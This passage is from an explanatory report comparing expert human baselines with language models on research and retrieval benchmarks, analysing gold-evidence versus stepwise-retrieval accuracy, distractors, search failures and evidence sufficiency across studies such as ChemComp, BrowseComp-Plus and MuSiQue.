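kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two experts had a kappa of 0.46 when judging whether an answer preserved the guidance's meaning, and the LLM judge's kappa was 0.06 with one expert and 0.17 with the other. Agreement was higher on whether an answer added claims that were not in the guidance, with a kappa of 0.60 between the experts and 0.64 and 0.71 between the judge and each expert. So graders may be more reliable when they look for unsupported additions than when they judge whether meaning is preserved.

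### The results side by side

| Test | People | Conditions | Questions or statements | Human result | Model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | People searching the web | Limited time; questions screened to take over 10 minutes | 1,266 | 30% of those tried | 72.1% (GPT 5.4, 2026) |
| LongBench v2 | 24 students and graduates | Word search within the files; could give up after 15 minutes; 25 yuan per question | 503 | 53.7% | 57.7% (o1-preview, 2024) |
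| LitQA2 | 9 biologists | Web and journals, no AI; up to a week per quiz; $3 to $12 per question | 248 | 67.7% | 66.0% (PaperQA2, 2024) |
| OpenScholar | Researchers as writers, 16 scientists as graders | Search engines, no AI; 56 minutes per answer | 108 | Preferred 30% of the time, if there were no ties | Preferred 70% of the time (with GPT-4o, 2024) |
| WikiCrow | Wikipedia editors, 4 researchers as graders | Graders earned $10 or more per statement | 375 | 71.2% of cited statements supported | 86.1% (WikiCrow, 2024) |
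| PubHealthBench | 5 agency employees, not specialists | Search engines, no AI; about 2 minutes per question | 600 of 7,929 | 88% | 99.2% (MedGemma 27B with retrieval, 2026) |

The four results from 2024 are too old to describe current models, which would probably do better on all of those tests. Even the 2026 scores don't come from the strongest models now available. The human results could also change, since they all depend on conditions the researchers chose.

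Two of the comparisons, OpenScholar and WikiCrow, include some check of whether sources support the text, but the people and the model chose their own sources in both. None of the six comparisons tests whether experts and a model stay consistent with the same documents.

### What a fair comparison needs

Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know how the researchers produced it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also give the people's scores, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three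 developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

Full reporting lets readers see that a comparison is unfair, but doesn't make it fair. To compare how well people and models reason, researchers should give both the same documents, including any wrong ones the search returns. To compare whole research processes, they should let both search the same collection with the tools that suit them. The widest gap on IM-SciQA and the later model scores on LitQA2 both come from comparisons that used neither method.

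Human baselines need scores at more than one time limit, such as 5 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour. Giving people and models the same amount of time would be pointless because models work much faster. If human scores are still rising at one hour, the one-hour score understates what people can do.

The experts and the model also need the same incentives to answer or decline. On LitQA2, the team could have deducted money for the experts' wrong answers and told PaperQA2 about the same penalty. Experts who grade the answers shouldn't know who wrote them. They could still guess without names if one side writes three times as much, so all answers should have the same word limit and citation format.

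The last requirement is enough data. Suppose that experts really score 95% and a model 90%, and that each side answers its own random sample of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each side needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true scores. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With these numbers,

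n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

LongBench v2 and PubHealthBench had more human answers than this. LitQA2 had 266, and IM-SciQA had only 100 questions with gold evidence.

Giving the model and the experts the same questions can reduce the number needed, because neither can then get an easier set by chance. The size of the reduction depends on whether they miss the same questions. About 155 questions are enough if the model misses every question that the experts miss, plus some others, but using the same questions doesn't reduce the number if their failures are unrelated.

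These calculations treat all experts as equally good, which they aren't. The nine biologists on LitQA2 gave about 30 answers each, and their accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. If they were all equally good, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8.6 points. Removing that leaves √(11.9² − 8.6²), or about 8 points, as a rough estimate of how much the biologists differed in skill.

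With a spread that large, the average of two experts would typically be about 6 points from the average of all similar experts, however many questions the two answered. Reducing this error to 2 points would require about 17 experts. On an easier test such as IM-SciQA, experts probably differ less because most of them score near 100%, but two people are too few to confirm this.

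## How does accuracy change with the evidence supplied?

On IM-SciQA, GPT-5 scored 12.5 points lower when a search chose one of its two papers. By contrast, in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, a study of chemistry questions by Astaraki and colleagues at McMaster University and the chemical company BASF, all eleven models scored higher when they searched for evidence in steps than when researchers gave them the right passages, known as gold evidence. A control experiment in the same paper suggests that most of this advantage came from giving the models room to reason, and only a little from the search. If so, the result only weakly challenges the usual assumption that accuracy with gold evidence is an upper limit.

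### Three conditions on the same questions

Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built the ChemComp question set from recent chemistry preprints. Software cut the preprints' introductions into passages of up to 128 words, and language models turned these into a graph of substances and the relations between them. Each question follows a path of one to four links through the graph, each from a different passage.

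One question is, in effect, which process uses the simplest carboxylic acid, which chemists can make from carbon dioxide, as a safe substitute for carbon monoxide gas. The acid is formic acid, and the answer is carbonylation.

Astaraki and colleagues tested the models on 1,186 of these questions with no documents, with gold evidence and with stepwise retrieval. The gold evidence was one paragraph for each hop, all at once and without distractors. The paragraphs average 188 tokens, so even a four-hop question should come with only about 750 tokens of evidence. In stepwise retrieval, the model worked through a loop:

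1. The system searches the collection with the original question and returns ten passages of about 220 words each.
2. The model writes a partial answer that states what it has established so far.
3. It then either stops or writes a new query for the next missing fact.
4. After a new search, it sees the ten new passages, up to two of the best passages from each earlier search, and its own earlier queries and partial answers.
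5. It gives a final answer when it stops, or after five searches at most.

For the carbonylation question, the first partial answer might be formic acid, and the second query could be about the uses of formic acid as a substitute for carbon monoxide. GPT-5 mini compared the final answers with the reference answers, counting synonyms and chemical formulas as matches.

| Model | No documents | Gold evidence | Stepwise retrieval | Tokens written with gold evidence |
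|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.02% | 73.85% | 87.68% | 552 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 39.80% | 73.27% | 86.09% | 715 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.52% | 68.13% | 84.49% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.27% | 73.85% | 84.40% | 1,184 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.04% | 72.51% | 82.29% | 573 |
| GPT-4o | 32.29% | 56.32% | 81.96% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 45.11% | 71.68% | 80.86% | 713 |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.49% | 72.51% | 78.67% | 752 |
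| Grok 4 Fast | 40.85% | 72.26% | 77.66% | 780 |
| Mistral Large | 32.29% | 72.60% | 75.30% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.13% | 53.54% | 70.40% | 11 |
| Mean | 37.16% | 69.14% | 80.89% | |

These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models would probably score higher. But every model tested gained accuracy from gold evidence and gained again from stepwise retrieval.

### The search or the room to reason?

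The amount of text the models wrote, shown in the last column of the table, complicates the comparison between the gold and stepwise conditions. GPT-4o, Llama, Mistral Large and the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet have no built-in reasoning, and in the gold condition they gave only a short answer of 10 to 30 tokens. In the stepwise condition, they wrote between 429 and 715 tokens of queries and partial answers, so only that condition gave them a chance to work through the question one hop at a time.

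Astaraki and colleagues tested this explanation on three models. They supplied the same gold evidence, but told each model to split the question into single-hop questions, look for the evidence for each one and check it before answering. The share of the apparent advantage that this instruction accounts for is

share = (gold evidence with reasoning − gold evidence) / (stepwise retrieval − gold evidence)

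For GPT-4o, that is (78.08 − 56.32) / (81.96 − 56.32), or about 85%.

| Model | Gold evidence | Gold evidence, told to reason first | Stepwise retrieval | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.32% | 78.08% | 81.96% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.13% | 81.45% | 84.49% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.27% | 83.22% | 86.09% | 78% |

The thinking version of Claude gained ten points from the new prompt, even though it already reasoned before answering. So the instruction to take the hops one by one probably matters, as well as the extra space to reason.

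That leaves stepwise retrieval ahead by 3 to 4 points. With 1,186 questions, the margin of error on each difference is about 3 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples, and probably less because both runs used the same questions. Stepwise retrieval scored higher in all three comparisons, so it probably has a small real advantage. Astaraki and colleagues point out that length alone can't explain this advantage, because the standard version of Claude wrote more with gold evidence and the reasoning prompt (910 tokens) than with stepwise retrieval (715) and still scored lower.

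They attribute the remaining lead to timing, because the model receives each piece of evidence when it needs it. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the gold evidence may be incomplete. The carbonylation question describes formic acid as the simplest carboxylic acid, and neither of the two source passages printed with it contains that fact. It probably comes from the descriptions that Khodadad and colleagues added from Wikipedia and PubChem, a chemical database. A model that searches receives ten longer passages at a time, which may contain such facts. Giving the model the gold paragraphs one at a time, without search, would separate the two explanations, but the study did not test this.

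The contents of the gold condition are also somewhat uncertain. For the models that both papers cover, the scores with gold evidence are identical to two decimal places, so Astaraki and colleagues presumably reused the earlier runs. Khodadad and colleagues report that in those runs, gold evidence added about 1,400 tokens to GPT-4o's input but only about 485 to GPT-5's. If GPT-4o got the shorter version when told to reason first, some of its 22-point gain came from reading less text. Either way, 56.32% is well below what GPT-4o could score with the right passages.

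The other eight models had no such control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by 13.8 points with stepwise retrieval, but that lead would shrink to 2 or 3 points if the reasoning prompt closed a similar share of the gap.

### What stepwise retrieval loses

Average scores don't show how many questions a model gets right with gold evidence but wrong when it searches. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of all questions only with stepwise retrieval, having failed them both from memory and with gold evidence. Its overall score was only 2.7 points higher than with gold evidence, so it must have lost about 11% of all questions, or roughly 15% of those it had answered correctly with gold evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the fewest such questions.

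Astaraki and colleagues also found that, when they searched, models gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly without documents. The rate was 2.7% for the standard Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.1% for Mistral Large. Misleading passages are a likely cause, but some of the original answers may have been lucky guesses, and a model can change its answer between two identical runs. Repeating the no-document test would show how many answers change by chance.

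When models still answered incorrectly after stepwise retrieval, the retrieved passages contained the right answer in 87.3% of cases, on average across the models. Astaraki and colleagues call these errors composition failures. In one of their examples, a question asks for a field of study, and the search finds a sentence about uranium chemistry research. Another passage mentions actinide chemists, and the model answers "actinide chemistry", a broader field.

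A search can find the answer without finding every step in the chain that leads to it, so a separate count covers only the wrong answers that followed a search covering every hop. These made up 58.6% of the errors. If that figure is right, perfect retrieval would still leave more than half of the errors.

The true share is probably lower. A language model did the labelling, and its instructions let it count a hop as covered if the key term appeared in a passage or even in the model's own query. A passage can name a substance without giving the fact needed to answer the question. This matters especially in chemistry, where terms such as "metal ions" appear in many passages.

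### Errors with the right passages

In their own paper, Khodadad and colleagues conclude that reasoning errors persist even with perfect retrieval. The highest score with gold evidence was 73.27%, from the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper shares its questions and many of its scores with the chemistry study, so it isn't independent confirmation, but its details help explain the errors.

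The most useful breakdown is by number of hops. With gold evidence, the 14 models averaged about 74% on one-hop questions and 60% on four-hop questions. Longer chains clearly reduce accuracy, but much less than they would if each hop succeeded independently 74% of the time, which would give a four-hop score of about 30%. The errors on one-hop questions can't come from failing to combine passages, because each question needs only one passage and the model was given it.

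Faulty questions account for some of the models' errors. Chemists reviewed 120 of the questions and rated 12 poor, mostly because they had more than one valid answer. Given the sample size, the true share of poor questions could be from 6% to 17%. Even 17% would not explain all of the 26% of one-hop questions that models missed.

Khodadad and colleagues also traced the source of wrong answers on 50 difficult or moderately difficult questions. In 61% of cases, the models picked the wrong thing from the supplied text. In the other 39%, the answer did not occur in the text and seemed to come from memory. Those answers were factually inconsistent as well as incorrect, even though the models had the right passages.

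For comparison, the same paper includes 980 chemistry questions from HotpotQA. It reports an average accuracy of 79% on these with gold evidence, but that includes 1.12% for Mistral Large, which must be a technical failure. Among the 12 other models that answered both sets, gold evidence raised the average by about 32 points on each, from 53% to 85% on HotpotQA and from 33% to 64% on ChemComp. Models did better on HotpotQA with evidence largely because they already scored higher without it.

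### Tests where gold evidence wins

On two other benchmarks, models are more accurate with gold evidence than with search, which is the usual result. The first, FRAMES (Krishna, Krishna et al., 2025, *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*), has 824 questions, each written by people using 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. One question is how much earlier the groundhog Punxsutawney Phil would have to have been alive to make a prediction in the same state as the US capital. Answering it takes some arithmetic as well as the facts.

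The main results are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from May 2024, so the scores are only of historical interest:

| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 40.8% |
| Two articles from one search | 45.2% |
| Four articles from one search | 47.4% |
| Five rounds of searching | 66% |
| All the gold articles | 72.9% |

The four articles from a single search included only 15% of those needed, so the small gain isn't surprising. In each of the five rounds, the model wrote five queries, and BM25 retrieved up to ten articles for each. The first version of this loop did much worse, partly because the model kept repeating itself. Asked for the middle name of the president who died on the same day of the year as Virginia Woolf, it found her date of death and then settled on Franklin D. Roosevelt. Six of its eleven queries were about Roosevelt, and it never reached Eisenhower, the right president.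 Krishna and colleagues raised accuracy to 66% by adding examples of good searches and telling the model to think step by step and not to repeat queries.

When Gemini was given all the gold articles, about 80% of its errors were on questions that involved numbers, tables or a final conversion, such as writing a year in Roman numerals. On the numerical questions, it did slightly better after searching than with the gold articles. The search version included the instruction to think step by step, so the improvement could be the same effect as in the chemistry study.

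*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) allows a cleaner test of search than the original BrowseComp because it uses a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The original questions require the live web, so a better score could come from either a better model or a better search engine. To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. Removing questions without complete evidence left 830 of the original 1,266. Each remaining question has an average of about six gold evidence documents, and the collection also contains distractors from web searches on parts of the questions.

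The models generated their own search queries, controlled when to stop, and received the start of five documents after each search. Only the search method changed, from BM25 to the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The team also gave two models all the gold evidence without a search.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3 embeddings | All gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | Not tested |
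| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% | 28.67% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% |

A better search method alone raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points. It also raised the share of cited documents that belonged to the gold evidence from 71.8% to 83.4%.

GPT-4.1 gained far more from gold evidence, with its accuracy rising from 35% to 93%. Although it has no built-in reasoning, it could combine the facts in nearly every case once it had them. Annotators who checked its remaining errors confirmed that the documents contained the answers. The score is high partly because Chen and colleagues had already removed questions with insufficient evidence. Not every ChemComp question had such a human check.

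The number of searches a model runs affects accuracy as much as the search method does. With the better method, GPT-5 ran about 22 searches per question and GPT-4.1 about 9. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B allows a fairer comparison because its reasoning effort is adjustable. It scored 13.37% on the low setting, with about 2 searches per question, and 34.58% on the high setting, with about 24. The high setting also gives the model more room to reason, so the additional documents don't account for all of the gain.

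The findings of BrowseComp-Plus and the chemistry study can both be right, because their searches had very different chances of success. On the chemistry questions, the stepwise searches covered every hop about 84% of the time, so models lost little by not being given the gold evidence, and the extra reasoning more than made up for that loss. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single search using the full question and the better search method returned only 14.5% of the gold evidence in the top five results. Even after about 22 searches, GPT-5 had found only 79% of it.

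A larger collection might make the search even harder. Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million web documents, making the collection nearly 100 times larger, although the paper says ten times. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.36% to 7.11% with the embedding search but rose from 3.49% to 5.42% with BM25. They ran this test only on models that already scored poorly, so the scores had little room to fall. By November 2026, researchers had paired BrowseComp-Plus questions with a collection of 553 million documents, and *CORE* (2026) uses this version as one of its tests.

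Accuracy also depends on the language of the test. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus in twelve languages. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, gpt-oss-20B scored 42.86% on the English part and 11.93% overall, which implies about 9% for the other eleven languages. The English part has only 70 questions, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

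### Long papers with tables and figures

The studies so far replaced gold evidence or a model's memory with a search. *BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) tested replacing the reading of a whole document with a search. Its 11,857 questions cover 262 computer science papers, and the evidence may be in the text, a table or a figure. A judge model, Qwen-Plus, scored the answers from 0 to 5.

Gemini 3 scored 3.99 when it was given the paper directly. When a search tool called ColPali picked three pages for it, the score fell to about 2.3. Scores fell most on questions that compare several things, from 3.2 to 1.0. This would be expected if the search often missed a needed page, because the model can't make a full comparison without information on everything being compared. But Xiang and colleagues didn't test Gemini with only the right pages, so their results don't show how much of the loss came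 from missing pages. The model also had only one search per question, and a second or third might have recovered much of the loss.

Two models with direct access to a paper scored lower when the evidence extended further into it. ChatGPT-5 scored 4.69 when all the evidence was on the first two pages, but 3.88 when it extended to pages 11 to 20. Gemini 3 fell from 4.37 to 3.35. Distance into the paper is one possible explanation, but later pages may also give rise to harder questions. Tables were harder than text or figures for both models. Gemini scored 4.25 on questions that relied mainly on text, 4.07 on figures and 3.37 on tables.

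The number of hops made almost no difference. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.43 on two-hop questions and 4.42 on questions with three or more. Asking for reasoning first, which helped a lot on the chemistry questions, slightly lowered Gemini's score on these questions, from 3.99 to 3.79. A reasoning prompt therefore doesn't reliably help every model on every task. The judge's scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms, since a one-point drop on a scale of five doesn't correspond to a known number of wrong answers.

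### Distractors, order and length

Real searches return irrelevant passages along with the right ones. To measure how much the irrelevant ones lower accuracy, *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) starts with the gold passages of MuSiQue questions and replaces the facts in each chain with fictional ones, so that models can't answer from memory. It then adds passages that lead along false chains, each leaving the right chain at a different hop.

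In the question about Buddy Hield, the first change would give the tournament a fictional MVP who plays for a fictional team. The second might add one passage about the tournament's top scorer, who is a different player, and one about that player's team. A model that overlooks the word "MVP" could then use the passages about the wrong player and give a plausible but incorrect answer.

| Evidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match | Qwen2.5-7B, exact match |
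|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages | 59.08% | 34.96% |
| Gold passages with fictional facts | 50.86% | 24.77% |
| Fictional facts and distractors | 47.74% | 19.30% |
| No documents | 0% | 0% |

The distractors lowered Gemini's score by about 3 points and the much smaller Qwen model's by more than 5. The paper's main results list a lower Gemini score for the same condition, 44.27%, which would make the drop nearly 7 points. In either case, the fictional facts reduced accuracy more than the distractors did. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on memory even when given the passages. That is plausible, but a language model rewrote the passages and may have made some harder to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.86% on the original MuSiQue questions and 40.25% with both changes, so models newer than GPT-4o were affected too.

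Adding passages also makes the input longer, which could lower scores by itself. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) separates the effect of distractors from that of length by keeping the input length fixed and changing only the share of distractors that closely resemble the evidence. The first few of these distractors caused most of the drop in scores across several models, input lengths and question sets, including HotpotQA. This suggests that a filter that removes half of the misleading passages might help much less than half as much as one that removes them all. But each question came with a single gold passage, so even on HotpotQA the experiment mostly tested whether a model could find the right passage rather than whether it could combine two.

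When the evidence is spread over two passages, their positions also matter. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) placed distractors between the passage for the first hop and the passage for the second. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased, and fell further when they were on the same topic. Accuracy was also consistently lower when the second hop's passage came before the first's. A search system ranks passages by relevance to the query, so it may not return them in the order of the hops.

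Accuracy also depends on where the question appears. In tests of reasoning models, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found the largest drop when unrelated chat history came after the question, because models tended to respond to the last message. It recommends putting the retrieved material first and the question last.

In the chemistry study, distractors lowered accuracy by misdirecting the search loop. In some runs, the model settled on a similar but wrong family of chemicals, and its later queries kept returning to it. This happened on 11.1% of questions for GPT-5 and 24.2% for Mistral Large. Average accuracy was 30.9% when it happened and 84.8% when it didn't. The 54-point difference overstates the harm, because a search is more likely to go wrong on a question that is already difficult.

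The length of the evidence by itself seems to matter less. With gold evidence, models answered about 80% of the chemistry questions correctly when the evidence was under 150 tokens, and accuracy declined only mildly as the evidence got longer. That decline may itself come from the number of hops, since a question with more hops has more paragraphs. GPT-4.1's 93.49% on BrowseComp-Plus also suggests that length matters less. Documents in that collection average about 5,200 words, so six of them would make roughly 31,000 words, more than forty times the evidence for a four-hop chemistry question. However, for 6% of the questions, the gold evidence didn't fit into Qwen3-32B's input.

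### One model, several scores

The evidence supplied can change a model's rank as well as its score. On the chemistry questions, GPT-5 came first without documents, eighth with gold evidence and seventh with stepwise retrieval. When stepwise retrieval replaced gold evidence, Mistral Large fell from fourth to tenth and GPT-4o rose from tenth to sixth.

Some of these changes in rank mean little. Less than a point separated fourth place from eighth in the gold condition, so Mistral could easily have come eighth. But Mistral's standing against GPT-4o really did reverse, from a 16-point lead with gold evidence to a deficit of nearly 7 points with stepwise retrieval.

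The gap between two models also depends on the evidence they are given. GPT-4.1 beat Qwen3-32B by 25 points on BrowseComp-Plus when both used the better search method, but by only 10 when both had all the gold evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen's main weakness is using the search tool, since it ran fewer than one search per question on average. A developer who chose the smaller Qwen model would lose fairly little if they supplied the right documents, but more than two thirds of the correct answers if the model had to find them.

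## Where does a search fail, and does the model notice?

A search can fail in three ways to supply a fact the model needs. The search system may not be able to find the right passage, whatever the query. The model may never search for it. Or the search may return the passage without the fact in it.

All three could happen with the question about Buddy Hield's team. The collection might have no page on Hield. The model might mistake another player for the MVP and never search for Hield. Or the model might get a page that gives Hield's height, college and birthplace but not his team. A better search method can't help in the last case, and it may not help a model that is looking for the wrong player.

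A model that notices the gap can search again or abstain. Otherwise it will probably guess or answer from parametric memory.

### The right passage without the fact

In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) checked the evidence for every hop of 2,417 MuSiQue questions. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, split each question into simpler ones. BM25 retrieved three passages for each simpler question, and these were added to the passages from earlier steps.

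GPT-4.1-mini then judged, for each hop, whether the passages collected so far, taken together, contained the answer to MuSiQue's own sub-question. It didn't see the expected answer, so it couldn't simply look for a matching name. In one example from its instructions, the question is where Trey Parker was born. The passage names Parker as a creator of *South Park* but gives no birthplace, so the right verdict is no. In a MuSiQue question that the paper uses as an illustration, the second hop is to find a character's name. The search returns the gold passage, but the name isn't in it.

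The judge found 68.5% of first hops answerable, 43.7% of second hops, 30.7% of third hops and 18.5% of fourth hops. One likely reason is that later hops depend on the answers to earlier ones.

Mo and colleagues then checked whether the search had returned the gold passage for each hop. Of 6,401 hops, 30.7% lacked the gold passage. Another 27.3% had the passage but, according to the judge, lacked the fact. They call this second group "extraction failures" and calculate that it makes up 47% of all deficient hops. If so, even a search that always returned the gold passage would leave nearly half of the deficiencies.

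The 47% is 1,749 extraction failures out of 3,711 deficient hops. The paper also gives a second count, with only 598 extraction failures. In the first count, the gold passage is considered present if it is anywhere among the accumulated passages, while in the second, the search for that hop must have returned it.

| Where the gold passage has to be | Hops with the gold passage | Of those, answerable | Extraction failures | Share of deficient hops |
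|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the accumulated passages | 4,439 | 2,690 | 1,749 | 47% |
| In the results for that hop | 3,275 | 2,677 | 598 | 18% |

The first count includes 1,164 more hops with the gold passage, but the judge found only 13 more hops answerable, about 1% of that increase. Even when the search for a hop missed the gold passage, the judge found 15% of hops answerable from other passages. So the judge probably never saw the gold passage on most of the additional hops. The search may have returned it later in the run, after the point the judge was checking.

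The second count also fits Mo and colleagues' remark that extraction failures stay at around 9% of hops at every depth, since 598 is 9.3% of all hops. It is probably the better estimate. By that count, a perfect search could fix about four fifths of the deficiencies.

Extraction failures are much rarer on HotpotQA, at 3.1% with BM25 and 4.5% with Contriever, an embedding-based search method. On 2WikiMultihopQA, they affect 2.7% of comparison questions and 16.6% of multi-step ones. The failures occur on all three benchmarks, but the "nearly half" figure comes from only one of them and depends on how failures are counted.

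### Missing facts or faulty questions?

Some of the 598 may be the judge's mistakes. People checked 100 of its positive verdicts and 100 of its negative ones, and disagreed with 16 in total. In 12 of those, the judge missed an answer that people found. If about 12% of all its negative verdicts are wrong, it wrongly rejected roughly 390 of the 3,259 hops it rejected. These mistakes seem most likely where the gold passage is present, because it usually contains an answer the judge could miss, so they could account for a large part of the 598.

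Other failures may be faults in MuSiQue. For each extraction failure, Mo and colleagues searched the collection for a passage that stated the needed fact, and in 97.7% of cases they found none. The name "extraction failure" is therefore misleading, since there was usually nothing to extract. A model that relies only on the documents should abstain when no passage states the fact, but the benchmark would count that as a failure.

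Such faults may come partly from the 2,304 sub-questions drawn from database entries, such as which company distributed the film *UHF*. A passage can mention both the film and the company without explaining how they are connected. People would need to read a sample of the 598 hops to separate faulty questions from mistakes by the judge.

Mo and colleagues argue that the failures come from the collection because, on hops where both BM25 and Contriever found the gold passage, 77% of the failures under BM25 recurred under Contriever. This shows that the choice of search method isn't the main cause. But the same model judged both runs, and it would probably make many of the same mistakes twice.

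### What a second search gains

Mo and colleagues also trained a small network to flag hops whose retrieved passages lacked the needed fact, and tried two ways to repair them. The first reworded the sub-question and added three more passages. The second fetched 20 passages for the hop, reordered them with a slower, more accurate model and kept the best three.

| Accuracy | No repair | Flagged hops only | Every hop |
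|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, more passages | 51.9% | 55.6% | 54.6% |
| MuSiQue, reordering | 51.8% | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| HotpotQA, more passages | 48.1% | 53.2% | 57.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, more passages | 78.8% | 78.9% | 78.7% |

On MuSiQue, repairing only the flagged hops did about as well as repairing all of them, with half the extra searches. On three-hop questions, adding passages only at flagged hops raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while adding them at every hop lowered it by 2.1.

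The gains came from hops that had lacked the gold passage, where extra passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points and reordering raised it by 25.3. Accuracy hardly changed on extraction failures (−0.5 points), as expected if the fact isn't in the collection.

The large gain from reordering suggests that BM25 ranked many of the missing passages in its top 20 results, but not in the top three.

### The passage the model never asks for

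A model can also miss a retrievable passage because it never sends a query that would find it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this search drift in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. One of their examples is the question "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" Frederick Douglass published the newspaper, and Helen Pitts Douglass was his second wife. The system searched for the newspaper, the publisher and the marriage all at once, and found William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the newspaper. It then used its remaining searches to look into Nell's marriage.

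The record of a failed search doesn't show whether another query would have found the passage, and nobody can try every query. But if a model finds the passage after a change that doesn't affect the search method or the collection, then a different query could have found it the first time. If the model still doesn't find it, that doesn't show that every query would have failed.

The change that Wei and colleagues made was to have the model keep a list of open sub-questions. It works like this:

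1. The system runs one search with the original question, and the model writes the list from the question and the results.
2. The model picks an open item and searches for it.
3. It marks the item as resolved if the new passages settle it, and records which passages did so. Otherwise the item stays open.
4. It answers when nothing is open, or when it reaches the limit of 15 rounds.

Software outside the model stops items from silently disappearing. It can't stop the model from marking an item as resolved too early.

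Wei and colleagues compared this with the same system without the list, using GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, and sorted the wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| A needed passage is missing | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error, including items resolved too early | 52 | 138 |
| The model gave up | 36 | 70 |
| The judge rejected an answer that contains the reference | 81 | 91 |
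| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

Wrong answers with missing evidence fell by 148, but the total fell by only 18, mostly because reasoning errors and abstentions increased. With a different search model, wrong answers with missing evidence similarly fell from 383 to 274, while the total fell only from 577 to 572.

The paper's main accuracy scores show a larger improvement, from 44.9% to 50.2%, which would mean 53 fewer wrong answers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the totals don't match but don't explain why. By a simpler measure, whether the reference appears in the answer, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 49.1%. So the list probably does help, but it nearly doubles the cost per question.

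The fall from 382 to 234 overstates how much evidence the list recovered, because the two systems' errors are labeled differently. If a model answers without a passage it needs, the error usually counts as missing evidence when there is no list. With the list, it counts as a reasoning error if the model had marked the item as resolved. The paper doesn't report how many of the 138 reasoning errors lack a passage. If 52 were genuine reasoning errors, the same number as without the list, the other 86 would be missing evidence, and that total would have fallen only from 382 to 320. Some of the 34 additional abstentions may lack a passage too. Counting missing passages regardless of how the model marked the list would give a fair comparison.

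Wei and colleagues conclude that the main problem has moved from finding evidence to checking whether it is sufficient. That seems partly right, but with the list, missing evidence was still the largest error category, and it made up 55% of the errors on four-hop questions.

*AgentHop* (2026) tests newer models on questions about scientific papers that cite one another. On questions that needed more than one paper, 34% to 44% of the failures by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex involved answering too soon, compared with 20% for Gemini 3 Pro.

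Other models had different weaknesses. Gemma 4 31B answered 86% of questions correctly when it found both papers, but it found both only about half the time. MiniMax-M2.7 found papers about as often as other leading open models, but even when it had the right papers, its accuracy was 17 points lower on questions that needed two of them. A list of open questions might help Gemma search, but it would probably help MiniMax less.

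### When is the evidence sufficient?

Ideally, a model would abstain until it has enough evidence and answer from then on. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) presents a training method for this. Each question comes with four sets of documents, which contain none of the evidence needed, part of it, just enough, and more than enough. The model learns to abstain on the first two sets and answer on the other two.

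An earlier benchmark, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), tested 18 models released up to September 2024. In one of its three tasks, a language model had rewritten the documents to remove the answer. For example, a question asks whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or took public transport in 2009, but the passage gives those figures only for 2015. The models had instructions to answer "unknown" in such cases. In the other two tasks, the documents contradicted each other or common knowledge, for instance by stating that wood is magnetic.

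The best model from each of seven developers scored between 30.3% and 76.8% on the three tasks combined, and larger models weren't always better. The combined score is hard to interpret because a model must abstain in one task, point out a contradiction in another, and repeat a false statement from the document in the third.

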